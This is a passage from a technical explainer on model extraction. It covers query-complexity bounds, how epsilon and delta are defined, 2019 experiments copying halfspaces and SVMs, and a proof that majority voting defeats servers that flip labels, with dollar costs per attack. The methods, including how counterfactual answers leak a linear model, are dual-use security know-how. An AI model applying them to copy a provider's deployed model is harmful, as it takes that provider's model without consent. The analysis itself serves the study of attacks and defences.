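Later papers have kept the definition. *Navigating the Deep* reports a relative error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space, so its delta is 0.27. This is the share of inputs on which the error may be larger, not the share of runs in which the attack fails, as a reader used to PAC learning might assume. The paper also plots epsilon against delta for a single finished copy. Leaving out more inputs lowers the largest remaining error, so epsilon falls as delta grows, steeply at first, then levels off once delta is large enough to leave out the inputs that depend on weights the attack never recovered.

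*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), which attacks one component of the type of network behind language models, also uses the letter delta but draws x from a distribution D. Three other papers write xi instead and concentrate on the case where xi is zero. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks whose units scale negative values instead of setting them to zero, *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) covers a common kind of image classifier, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that return only labels. The choice of letter doesn't show what the probability is taken over, so a reader has to check. Delta is a share of inputs if the probability is over the input x, and a share of runs if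 it is over the adversary's randomness.

Delta has two other meanings in privacy research, which can add to the confusion. (ε, δ)-differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of a computation's outputs. Epsilon caps the ratio between the probabilities with and without that record, and delta is a small extra allowance. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses "PAC privacy" for a guarantee that no adversary can infer secret data with probability above 1 − δ, so a large delta there means good protection.

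### Choosing delta

Some attacks don't need a delta. Against the threshold model, five queries of binary search narrow t down to an interval 1/32 wide, whose midpoint is within 0.016 of t. This works for every t, so the attack has confidence 1. If neither the attack nor the server uses randomness, the attack either always works on a given target or never does, so its confidence for that target is 1 or 0.

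Some randomised attacks also have confidence 1. For instance, an adversary can steal a linear regression model with d + 1 queries drawn at random from a continuous distribution and succeed with probability 1. With rounded numbers, though, an unlucky draw can make the solution inaccurate.

When an attack needs a delta, making it small usually takes few extra queries. The threshold attack needs 228 queries for a delta of 0.01, compared with 149 for 0.05, because the count grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. How small to make delta depends on how serious a failure would be and whether the adversary would notice it.

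When a run of the threshold attack fails, the adversary still gets a copy and no warning. The adversary can instead accept a copy only if the largest no and the smallest yes are at most 0.02 apart. With this check, the adversary never accepts a bad copy, but rejects about 20% of runs, and three quarters of the rejected copies are fine. The check turns the attack from a Monte Carlo algorithm, which can be wrong without warning, into a Las Vegas algorithm, which is never wrong but may report failure. After a reported failure, the adversary needs some more queries, but a silent failure can be worse. For instance, a spammer who trusts a bad copy of the filter might send a million messages that the real filter blocks.

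Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an attack on halfspaces that can detect some of its own failures. The server defends itself by answering each query with a slightly different halfspace, drawn at random around the true one, and the adversary has to guess an upper bound on how much these vary. The adversary sends random queries, multiplies each one by the label it gets back (+1 or −1) and averages the results. The direction of the average gives the copy's weights. The average gets shorter as the noise grows, and the algorithm reports failure if it is too short.

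If the guessed noise bound is correct, the copy is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true noise is at least 20 times the bound, the algorithm reports failure with probability at least 1 − δ. Between those two cases, neither guarantee applies, so the adversary may get a bad copy without warning.

An adversary who wants to copy every one of many targets needs a smaller delta for each. If 100 independent attacks each have a delta of 0.01, the probability that all of them succeed may be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the attacks are not independent, perhaps because every server gets the same random queries, there may be no guarantee at all. The union bound then only limits the probability of at least one failure to 100 × 0.01 = 1. To have at least a 95% chance of copying all 100 models, whether or not the attacks are independent, the adversary can set delta to 0.05/100 = 0.0005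 for each. For the threshold attack, that means 377 queries per target. An adversary who needs only most of the models can keep delta at 0.01, where the expected number of failures is at most one.

Failed runs can be very cheap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a halfspace with 64 features using 900 queries, which would cost 9 cents at Amazon's price. When the server flipped 40% of the labels at random, they needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65. Suppose attacks at these prices worked only one time in ten. With 29 independent runs, the adversary would have a 95% chance of at least one good copy, for $2.61 without the noise or about $106 with it. It would still have to test the copies to find a good one.

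Other attacks cost more. The one that failed ten times on the 420-parameter network used about 34 million queries, which would cost roughly $3,400 per attempt at the same price. A provider might also notice the queries and close the account.

Delta is an upper bound on an attack's failure probability for the worst target in the class, so a delta of 0.9 doesn't mean that the attack usually fails. The bound may be loose, or the defender's own model may be one that the attack copies every time. Even a true success rate of 10% is a serious threat when each run costs a few dollars. At that rate, an adversary who attacks ten servers in independent runs has a 65% chance of copying at least one model.

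Delta is also specific to one attack. The threshold attack with 20 random queries fails about two times in three, but binary search copies the same model with five queries and never fails. An extraction guarantee is a lower bound on the success of a single adversary. To feel safe, a defender would need an upper bound on the success of every adversary limited to a given number of queries. PAC privacy offers this kind of bound for training data.

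## Working out how many queries are needed

A query count is sufficient if some attack meets the guarantee with that many queries, and necessary if no attack can meet it with fewer. The threshold attack's 149 random queries are sufficient but not necessary, since binary search reaches the same epsilon with five.

### Random queries and a finite class

Suppose the adversary draws m queries at random from the customers' distribution D and outputs any model in the class F that fits all the answers. At least one model fits, because the target is in F. Call a model bad if it disagrees with the target on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad model matches the target's answer to a random query with probability below 1 − ε, so the probability that it fits all m answers is below

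(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

If F is finite, it contains at most |F| bad models. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fits all the answers is at most |F| × e^(−εm). If none does, every model the adversary could pick has error at most ε. Requiring |F| × e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give the same formula up to a constant factor.

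A halfspace with 64 weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 2^512 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is 354.9. With ε = δ = 0.01, the query count is (354.9 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 35,950.

Nearly all of this count comes from the size of the class. If we tighten delta to one in a million, the ln(1/delta) term rises from 4.6 to 13.8 and the count rises by less than 3%, to about 36,870. Halving epsilon instead doubles the original count to about 71,900. Each extra bit in the model's description adds 69 queries, so storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 8 nearly doubles the original count.

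The formula works for every D, but it can overestimate the number of queries needed. The union bound adds up the failure chances of all the bad models as if no two could fail together, although nearly identical models tend to do so. For a threshold stored in 32 bits, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,259 queries. The direct calculation gave 149, and it holds for any real number t.

### Infinite classes

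If the weights can be any real numbers, |F| is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. The standard remedy is to count instead the ways the class can label a set of inputs. A class *shatters* a set if, for every way of assigning yes and no to its members, some model in the class gives those answers. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single input either answer, but no threshold answers yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one. For halfspaces through the origin, the VC dimension equals the number of features, and allowing an offset adds one.

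A classic result is that any learner that fits all the answers needs at most on the order of (V log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε random examples, where V is the VC dimension. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the log(1/ε) factor with a learner that trains many models on overlapping parts of the data and combines them by majority vote. The combined model may not be in the original class, so an adversary who wants a single halfspace may have to accept the older bound.

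Hanneke's count, of order (V + log(1/δ))/ε, matches a lower bound up to a constant factor. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least

max{ (V − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) }

random examples on some distribution. The 8-bit halfspaces have V = 64, so with ε = δ = 0.01 the two terms are 197 and 456. On the worst distribution, the number of random queries they require is therefore somewhere between 456 and 35,950.

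A proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), which covers ordinary learners as well as quantum ones, shows where V/ε comes from. In an example with 65 inputs that the class shatters, one input has 96% of the probability and the other 64 share the remaining 4% equally. Because the class shatters the set, the label of one input reveals nothing about the others. A copy with 1% error can be wrong on at most 16 of the 64 rare inputs. Guesses about unseen inputs are wrong half the time, so the learner typically has to see 32 of the rare ones. That takes about 1,100 random examples, nearly all of which land on the common input. An adversary who knew which inputs were rare could query all 64 directly.

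These counts assume that the target is in the class. If it might not be, the ε in the denominator becomes ε², according to the bounds collected in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). At ε = 0.01, this requires a hundred times as many examples, up to constant factors.

### What choosing the queries saves

Suppose the adversary wants to copy a threshold t between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, and customers' inputs are uniform. By the same calculation as before, the random attack needs ln(0.01)/ln(0.999), or about 4,600, queries. Binary search needs nine, because the remaining interval is then 1/512 wide and its midpoint is within 0.001 of t. Halving ε would add about 4,600 queries to the random attack and one to binary search.

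The figure for binary search assumes that inputs are uniform. If most customers' inputs fell inside the remaining interval of width 1/512, the copy could be wrong on most of them. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) points out that a learner who must succeed on an unknown distribution needs some access to it, because otherwise all the probability could lie in a region the learner never queried.

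Unlabelled inputs are enough, though. The adversary can collect 4,603 real inputs, sort them and use binary search to find where the answers change from no to yes. This reveals all 4,603 labels with 13 paid queries instead of 4,603. The copy then meets the same guarantee as the random attack, whatever the distribution.

For halfspaces through the origin, choosing the queries reduces the number needed from order d/ε to order d log(1/ε), where d is the number of features. The method that halved the arc in two dimensions also works on the *version space*, the set of weight vectors that fit every answer so far. If inputs are rotationally symmetric, a geometric error of 0.0001 means one disagreement in about 31,000 inputs. With that rate as ε and 64 features, d/ε is about two million and d log₂(1/ε) is about 960, ignoring constant factors.

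### The fewest yes-or-no answers that could be enough

A counting argument shows how much further an adversary could reduce the number of queries. Suppose the class contains N models, any two of which are more than 2ε apart, so that no copy is within ε of two of them. Fix the adversary's random choices in advance. What it does then depends only on the answers, and q yes-or-no answers can turn out in at most 2^q ways. The adversary can therefore output at most 2^q different copies, each good for at most one of the N models. If the server picks one of the N at random, the attack succeeds with probability at most 2^q/N. A guarantee for every target is also a guarantee for a random one, so

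q ≥ log₂ N + log₂(1 − δ).

With ε = 0.001, we can fit 500 thresholds between 0 and 1 that are slightly more than 0.002 apart. Log₂ 500 is 8.97, and setting δ = 0.01 lowers this bound by only 0.014, so every attack needs at least nine queries. Binary search uses nine, so it is optimal here.

Accepting a high risk of failure lowers the bound only slightly. If an adversary needs to succeed in only one run out of a thousand, the bound falls by ten queries, which matters for a threshold but not for a model that takes hundreds of queries to steal.

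For halfspaces, we can compare volumes instead of counting separate models. A copy with geometric error at most 0.0001 is good only for targets within that distance. With 64 features, those targets make up about one part in 2^841 of all possible directions. Each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so an attack needs about 841 answers to have enough different copies to cover every direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, state more generally that describing a halfspace to within ε takes on the order of d log(1/ε) bits.

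### The noise-free experiments of 2019

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested these counts on servers that always answered correctly and returned only labels. They trained halfspaces on standard datasets as targets and attacked them with an algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which took about 50 lines of code. After each answer, the algorithm approximates the version space and generates an input that should shrink it quickly. Each run ended when the geometric error fell to a chosen ε. Only someone holding the target can check that error, but stopping when the copy had stabilized gave similar results.

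The 900-query, 9-cent attack mentioned earlier was on Digits, a dataset of small images of handwritten numerals, each with 64 features. It reached a geometric error of 0.0001, and every run took less than two minutes. Its 900 queries are about 7% more than the 841 that the volume argument requires. The comparison is loose, because the 841 applies to attacks that must work on every halfspace and the 900 comes from one target, but it leaves little room for a label-only attack to use fewer queries.

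On the Breast Cancer dataset, the attack took 400 queries (4 cents) to get below the same error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared it with Lowd and Meek's 2005 algorithm, which finds points on the boundary by line search, repeatedly halving a segment between an input that gets a yes and one that gets a no. For the older algorithm on Breast Cancer, they report 970 queries in their text but 940 in their table, with a geometric error of 0.162, an angle of about 9 degrees. On Digits, it took 1,879 queries and was still 39 degrees off.

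Lowd and Meek did not design their algorithm to minimise geometric error. Its query count grows as d log(1/(aε)), where d is the number of features and a is the size of the smallest weight relative to the length of the whole weight vector. A single feature with a very small weight can therefore make the attack need many more queries. Compared with a = 1, a value of 0.001 adds about ten to the base-2 logarithm, which is then multiplied by d.

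The other experiments used models with more complicated boundaries. A kernel SVM (support vector machine) is a classifier that draws a flat boundary in a transformed version of the input space, which can look curved in the original space. Tramèr and colleagues had attacked such models by using queries to search along lines for points near the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead generated random inputs, queried only the one that their current copy classified with the least certainty, and then retrained the copy.

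This reduced the number of queries from 11,301 to 1,001 on a mushroom dataset, from 1,101 to 119 on Breast Cancer, from 901 to 166 on Diabetes, and from 10,901 to 48 on Adult, an income dataset. However, the first three copies were three to four percentage points less accurate than those from the older attack. Less accurate copies need fewer queries anyway, so only the result on Adult, where accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%, is a clear improvement.

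For decision trees, the query count mostly rose instead. The earlier attack had relied on the server to accept incomplete inputs and identify the leaf each input reached. Without those features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used an algorithm that is more likely to query an input if a tree giving a different answer there would fit the earlier labels almost as well as the current tree. On Adult, the count rose from 18,323 to 244,188, which would have cost about $24 at Amazon's price. On Iris, a small dataset about flowers, it rose only from 246 to 361. On the steak survey it fell from 5,205 to 1,334, but that copy's accuracy differed from its target's by 21 points.

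### When choosing does not help

Suppose the target answers yes on a single interval between 0 and 1, customers' inputs are uniform, and epsilon is again 0.001. If the interval is 0.3 wide, at least one of three queries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 must fall inside it. Two binary searches of eight queries each then locate its ends, for a total of 19 queries.

If the interval is only 0.0011 wide, it could be in any of 909 separate places. Each "no" answer rules out only one of them, so the adversary may need about 900 queries to find the interval. It can't skip the search, because a copy that always answers "no" has an error of 0.0011, which is too high. With random queries, it would need about 4,200 to hit the interval with 99% probability, so choosing the queries reduces the number by a factor of four or five, compared with a factor of 500 for thresholds. The counting argument gives a lower bound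 of ten queries, which is correct but far too low because the adversary can predict nearly every answer and so learns much less than one bit from it.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing a 2005 result by Dasgupta. When a learner chooses which inputs drawn from D to have labeled, the number of labels it needs can range from order log(1/ε) to order 1/ε, depending on the target. An extraction guarantee has to use the count for the hardest target.

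Some halfspaces with an offset are also hard targets. If the target flags only a small share p of inputs, the adversary needs about 1/p random inputs to find a flagged one. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for Gaussian inputs, an adversary restricted to a pool of real inputs has to repeat this search many times. When the dimension d is high, random inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so flagged inputs give little help in finding the next one until the adversary has about d of them. The adversary therefore needs about d/p queries in total, up to logarithmic factors, unless the pool is exponentially large in d.

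An adversary who can choose inputs freely needs to do the 1/p search only once, so the algorithm needs about 1/p queries plus d times a power of log(1/ε). For 64 features and p = 0.001, the search for flagged inputs takes about 64,000 queries from a pool but only about 1,000 with free choice, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Even the 1,000 queries may be avoidable. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a learner who already has a few examples of the rare class can skip the search. A spammer, for example, already has plenty of spam. Another way is to query points extremely far from the origin, where the offset hardly affects the answer and about half of all directions get each answer. The server must accept such inputs, though, and a tiny amount of noise in the answers can make this method fail.

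Wang and Dughmi describe a two-dimensional case where being free to query any point greatly reduces the number of queries needed. For example, 1,000 customers' inputs might lie on a circle inside a square, with a straight boundary that cuts off just one of them. An adversary restricted to those inputs may have to query 999. But any line that cuts off part of a square also cuts off at least one of its corners, so an unrestricted adversary can start by querying the four corners, then use binary search along the edges to find where the boundary crosses them. Wang and Dughmi prove that order log(1/ε) queries are enough for every distribution on the square, if the learner can also draw unlabelled samples.

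The corner trick doesn't extend to many features. A box in 64 dimensions has 2^64 corners, and a halfspace can cut off any one of them, so if the server accepts only inputs inside the box, the adversary must again search for Angluin's single hidden string. Whether that corner matters depends on the distribution of customers' inputs. If they are spread evenly through the box, the adversary can ignore the corner at almost any epsilon, but if they cluster there, a handful of real inputs will reveal it.

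It also matters that the adversary can choose the inputs as well as the questions. In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, inputs arrive at random, each with one of several possible labels, and the learner may ask one yes-or-no question about each label, such as whether it belongs to a certain group. The learner needs at least on the order of (Q + ln(1/δ))/ε rounds, where Q measures how hard it is to tell the class's labels apart with the permitted questions. The best general upper bound is of order Q²/ε. If the questions can always split the remaining labels fairly evenly, it improves to Q/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Better questions reduce Q, but the 1/ε remains because the learner must still wait for rare inputs to arrive.

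Nobody has a general test for which infinite classes allow the exponential saving when queries are unrestricted. Wang and Dughmi construct a class in which someone who already knew the target could settle the labels of any sample with two well-chosen queries, while a learner who doesn't know the target needs a number of queries that grows as a power of 1/ε. They conjecture that the saving is possible exactly when a fixed number of queries can always halve the remaining possibilities.

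### Answers that carry more than one bit

If each answer carries up to k bits, q answers have at most 2^(kq) possible outcomes, and the lower bound falls to log₂ N divided by k. This is why linear regression takes only d + 1 queries, with confidence 1, when the server returns exact numbers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses the term "equation-solving attacks" for such methods, which recover parameters by solving a system of equations.

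They also work on logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum s and reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The adversary recovers s as ln(p/(1 − p)), so a reported probability of 0.9 means s = 2.197. Each answer gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters. For a model with d = 64 features, 65 queries are enough, whereas the label-only attack on Digits took 900.

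Rounding the answers changes the minimum less than one might expect. If the 65 parameters have 8 bits each, the adversary needs 520 bits in total. A probability rounded to two decimal places carries at most 6.7 bits, so at least 79 queries are necessary for exact recovery. (They may not be sufficient.)

Some services explain a decision with a *counterfactual*, the nearest input that would have received the other answer. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual can be enough to recover an entire halfspace, including its offset. Suppose a service refuses a loan to an applicant with features (1, 1) and replies that (1.6, 1.8) would have been just enough. If "nearest" means straight-line distance, the shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the weights are proportional to the difference,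 (0.6, 0.8). The counterfactual also lies on the boundary, so the offset is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.4. The target therefore approves the loan when 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is at least 2.4.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on how the service measures distance. If it adds up the absolute changes in each feature, the closest counterfactual usually changes only one feature and reveals less about the others. Otto and colleagues show that d + 1 counterfactuals are then enough. If the service returns only *robust* counterfactuals, which keep the new answer even after small changes, the adversary needs an ordinary query alongside each one.

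Decision trees are harder to recover this way. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) gives an upper bound on the number of queries, proportional to the product of the numbers of split points in each feature the tree uses. With ten split points per feature, the bound is on the order of 1,000 for three features and a million for six.

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) measured how the error falls as the query budget grows. The target was a logistic regression model with 68 features that predicts incomes. The error is the fraction of held-out inputs on which the copy and the target disagree, averaged over 20 runs. Two attacks received only labels. One queried random inputs, and the other, ActiveThief, chose inputs for which its current copy's predictions were uncertain. A third attack queried random inputs and received a counterfactual with each label.

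| Queries | Random inputs, labels | Chosen inputs, labels | Random inputs, labels and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |

Choosing inputs made little difference up to 50 queries, probably because the copy was still too poor to show which inputs were informative. By 5,000 queries, choosing inputs had reduced the error 25-fold. Across seven tasks, counterfactuals cut the number of queries needed for a 2% error by a factor of 5 to 200 compared with random labels.

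These are averages, so they have no delta. The counterfactual column also understates what an adversary could do. Gaikwad's counterfactuals are the nearest points by straight-line distance, and Otto and colleagues' theorem shows that the first such point determines the whole boundary. The attack used them as ordinary training examples, so its query counts reflect that method rather than how much the answers reveal.

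Gaikwad also derives a lower bound of order V/ε for label-only attacks on the worst distribution. The proof uses rare inputs like the 64 described earlier and assumes that a query hits any particular one with probability of order ε/V. This is true of queries drawn from D, but an adversary who constructs inputs may be able to query the rare ones directly. It is therefore safer to read the bound as a limit on adversaries who sample their queries from D.

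### Queries and computing time

These counts don't include computing time, and no computer could check 2^512 halfspaces one at a time to find one that fits the answers. With real-valued weights, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds a halfspace that fits a set of labels. Restricting the weights to 8 bits makes the class finite and the bound easy to prove, but also makes an exact fit harder to find.

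Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a 2010 method for halfspaces with an offset. Its label count grows only logarithmically in 1/ε for a fixed p, but its running time is exponential. Their own algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it works only if it can query inputs it makes up.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) considers an auditor who may send a model only certain queries that compare groups of people. Finding a smallest set of such queries that would identify the model is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case. The paper presents this as a barrier to extraction, but it is a weak one because an adversary doesn't need the smallest set. Repeatedly picking the query that best splits the remaining candidates often identifies the model with a few more queries than the minimum, and at 2019 prices a thousand extra queries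 cost ten cents.

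## Why noisy answers give a guarantee of 1 minus 2 delta

The query counts so far assume that the server always answers correctly. To prevent copying, a provider could return wrong labels on purpose. A single wrong label would ruin the 900-query attack on Digits, because its algorithm rules out every weight vector that contradicts an answer and would therefore rule out the true one. If the server flipped 10% of its labels at random, the chance of getting 900 correct answers would be 0.9⁹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴¹. Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, left this algorithm out of their noisy experiments because even small amounts of noise made it miss the target.

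The simplest remedy is to send every query several times and take the more common answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues derive in their Proposition 1 how many repeats this takes and what guarantee the adversary gets.

### Proposition 1

The flip rate, ρ (rho), is the highest probability, over all inputs, that the server returns a wrong label. Suppose a query-synthesis learner needs q = q(ε, δ) queries when every answer is correct. If ρ is below 1/2, an adversary can still implement ε-extraction, with confidence

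1 − 2δ

and query complexity

8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ).

With δ = 0.01, at least 98% of runs produce a copy within ε of the target.

The count grows only slightly faster than q, because the extra q is inside a logarithm. The flip rate matters much more. The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 25 at 0.4 and 2,500 at 0.49. At one half, every answer is a coin toss, so repeating queries reveals nothing, but the server's answers are also useless to its customers.

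### The proof

The adversary runs the noise-free learner unchanged and adds a voting step between it and the server. Whenever the learner requests the label of an input x, the adversary sends x to the server r times and gives the learner the label returned more often. At a flip rate of 0.1, three repeats reduce the chance of a wrong label from 10% to 2.8%. At a flip rate of 0.4, three repeats reduce it only from 40% to 35%, and reducing it to 2% takes about 100 repeats.

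To find the r that the whole attack needs, we can start with a single vote. Let X be the number of correct answers among the r repeats. Each answer is correct with probability at least 1 − ρ, so X averages at least r(1 − ρ), which is more than r/2. The vote can go wrong only if X is r/2 or less. A Chernoff bound limits the probability that a sum of independent random quantities falls far from its average. Here it gives

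Pr[ X ≤ r/2 ] ≤ e^(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/8).

The adversary holds q votes and wants the chance of any wrong result to be at most δ, so each vote may go wrong with probability at most δ/q. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/q and solving for r gives

r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ).

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the q votes is wrong is then at most q × δ/q = δ.

If every vote is right, the learner receives the same labels as it would from an honest server. It can still fail by its own bad luck, but only with probability at most δ. The attack therefore has two ways to fail, and a second use of the union bound gives

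Pr[ Err(f̂) > ε ] ≤ δ + δ = 2δ.

The total number of queries is r × q, which is the count in the proposition.

The proof needs the r answers to the same query to be independent, so it doesn't cover a server that stores its first answer and repeats it.

With more than two possible labels, voting can succeed even when most answers are wrong. Suppose there are ten labels and the server returns a wrong one 70% of the time, chosen evenly from the other nine. The correct label then appears in 30% of answers and each wrong label in about 8%, so the correct label soon becomes the most common answer.

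### Why epsilon stays the same

Voting removes the noise from the labels before they reach the learner. When all the votes are right, the learner outputs exactly the copy it would have produced without noise. Epsilon therefore stays the same, but the adversary needs more queries and the guaranteed confidence is lower. Fitting a model directly to the noisy labels would produce a less accurate copy.

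The learner chooses each query based on earlier answers, so a wrong vote could change its later queries considerably. The proof still holds, as we can see by comparing two runs in which the learner makes the same random choices but receives correct labels in the first and the results of votes in the second. The runs are identical until the first wrong vote, so if every vote is correct, they produce the same copy. The second run can therefore fail only if the first one does or if some vote is wrong.

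The bound on a wrong vote also holds for whatever input the learner picks next, because ρ is the highest flip rate over all inputs and the server draws fresh noise for each new query. The union bound doesn't require the votes to be independent.

### Why 2 delta is only an upper bound

The actual failure probability is lower than 2δ, partly because the union bound counts a run twice if the learner would have failed anyway and a vote also goes wrong. The server's random choices, which cause the noise, are independent of the learner's, so the probability of avoiding both failures is at least (1 − δ)². With δ = 0.01 that is 98.01%, compared with 98% from the union bound. A wrong vote may also do no harm, for example if it comes late in the attack, when the copy is already good enough.

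The largest gap comes from the Chernoff bound. For q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 2,282 repeats. With that many repeats, the exact binomial probability that any of the 900 votes goes wrong is below one in 10¹⁸, whereas the proof allows for one in 100. The second delta is therefore negligible in practice for an adversary who follows the formula.

### Getting back to 1 minus delta

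An adversary who wants to guarantee a confidence of 1 − δ can give each kind of failure half of the allowance. The learner runs with δ/2 in place of δ, and the votes together may also fail with probability at most δ/2. The number of repeats becomes

r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(2q/δ), with q = q(ε, δ/2).

For q = 900 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm rises from 11.4 to 12.1, so the attack needs 6% more queries if q stays the same. At a flip rate of 0.4 and Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the extra queries add about $12.50 to a bill of $205.

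Halving both allowances increases the number of queries more when the learner's own query count depends on δ. The earlier attack on a threshold with random numbers needs 149 queries for δ = 0.05 and 183 for δ = 0.025. Each query must also be repeated more times to correct for noise, so the total rises by about 37%.

### "There exists" and "for any"

The wording of Proposition 1 doesn't quite match the definition of an extraction attack, which requires success for any target in the class. The proposition assumes only that "there exists" a target for which the server's flip rate is below one half.

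This matters because a defence could use different flip rates for different targets. Suppose it flips 40% of labels when the server holds one halfspace and 60% when it holds another. For the second halfspace, nearly every vote gives the wrong label, so the adversary gets a copy of the opposite classifier. The attack therefore doesn't work on the whole class, even though the first halfspace satisfies the proposition's assumption.

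The proof shows that the attack works on every target whose flip rate is at most the ρ used to calculate r. To claim extraction against the class, we need a single ρ below one half that bounds the flip rate of every target. A server that flips every label with the same fixed probability meets this condition. The probability in the definition must be taken over the server's random choices as well as the adversary's, since either can now make a run fail.

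The adversary needs an upper bound on ρ before the attack, because r depends on it. If the flip rate is the same for every input, the adversary can get this bound by sending one input 10,000 times, which costs a dollar, and counting how often the less common label comes back. For a flip rate of 0.4, the measured rate will usually be within 0.01 of the true value. If the flip rate varies between inputs, testing one input gives little information about the others.

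### The price of noise for a 900-query attack

Suppose an attack needs 900 queries without noise, as on Digits, and δ = 0.01. Then ln(q/δ) = ln(90,000) = 11.41. At a flip rate of 0.4, (1 − 2ρ)² is 0.04, so the adversary must send each query 8/0.04 × 11.41, or about 2,280, times. The whole attack takes 2.05 million queries.

The adversary can reduce this by a factor of four without changing the attack, simply by using a better bound. Chen and colleagues analyse the same voting procedure with Hoeffding's inequality, another standard limit on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its average. It gives

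Pr[ X ≤ r/2 ] ≤ e^(−2r(1/2 − ρ)²) = e^(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/2).

The exponent is four times as large as in the earlier bound, so the adversary needs only a quarter as many repeats:

r = 2/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ).

The guarantee is still 1 − 2δ. The table gives both versions, with r rounded up and costs at Amazon's price.

| Flip rate | Repeats (constant 8) | Total queries | Cost | Repeats (constant 2) | Total queries | Cost |
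|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 143 | 128,700 | $13 | 36 | 32,400 | $3 |
| 0.4 | 2,282 | 2.05 million | $205 | 571 | 514,000 | $51 |
| 0.45 | 9,127 | 8.21 million | $821 | 2,282 | 2.05 million | $205 |
| 0.49 | 228,152 | 205 million | $20,534 | 57,038 | 51.3 million | $5,133 |

Even the constant of 2 is somewhat larger than necessary. At a flip rate of 0.4, about 440 repeats are enough according to the exact binomial probabilities, for a total of roughly 400,000 queries.

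A provider could make the attack expensive by choosing a flip rate close to one half, but customers would suffer first. If the server flipped 40% of its labels, a yes-or-no classifier that is right 95% of the time would be right only 59% of the time. Customers could repeat each query and take the majority answer, but they would have to pay for about 130 repeats to be 99% sure of getting the model's real answer.

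The totals in the table depend on q = 900, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured on one dataset. Nobody has proved that 900 queries are enough for every halfspace with 64 features, so the table shows what Proposition 1 would guarantee if 900 were enough. A real guarantee needs a proved count, which Chen and colleagues provide.

### A proved count for halfspaces

Chen and colleagues' method, dimension coupling, learns a halfspace through the origin by solving a series of two-dimensional problems. The learner starts with d directions at right angles to each other, one for each feature. It takes two of them and finds the direction of the target weight vector's projection onto the plane they span. It does this by searching around a circle, using only queries in that plane. It then replaces the two directions with the one it found. After d − 1 such searches, the one remaining direction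 defines the copy.

Chen and colleagues prove that if each search is accurate to within some small distance, the final geometric error is at most 5(d − 1) times that distance. For d = 64 and ε = 0.0001, each of the 63 searches must therefore be accurate to within 0.0001/315, or about 0.0000003. Without noise, binary search achieves this in 24 queries, so the total is 63 × 24 = 1,512 queries. The guarantee holds with confidence 1 for every halfspace through the origin.

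For q = 1,512, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the version of Proposition 1 with the constant 2 requires 597 repeats per query, or about 903,000 queries in all, which cost $90. This learner never fails when its labels are correct, so it can fail only if a vote gives a wrong label. The guarantee is therefore 1 − δ, or 99%, instead of 1 − 2δ, or 98%.

### Learning without votes

Voting is wasteful because the adversary has to be almost certain of each answer before making the next query. Chen and colleagues also designed a version of dimension coupling for noisy labels, in which later answers can correct earlier ones.

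In each two-dimensional search, the learner keeps a probability for every direction on the circle, starting with all directions equally likely. It picks a query that splits the total probability in half, so that yes and no are equally likely answers. After the query, it multiplies the probability of each direction that agrees with the answer by 2(1 − ρ) and that of each direction that disagrees by 2ρ.

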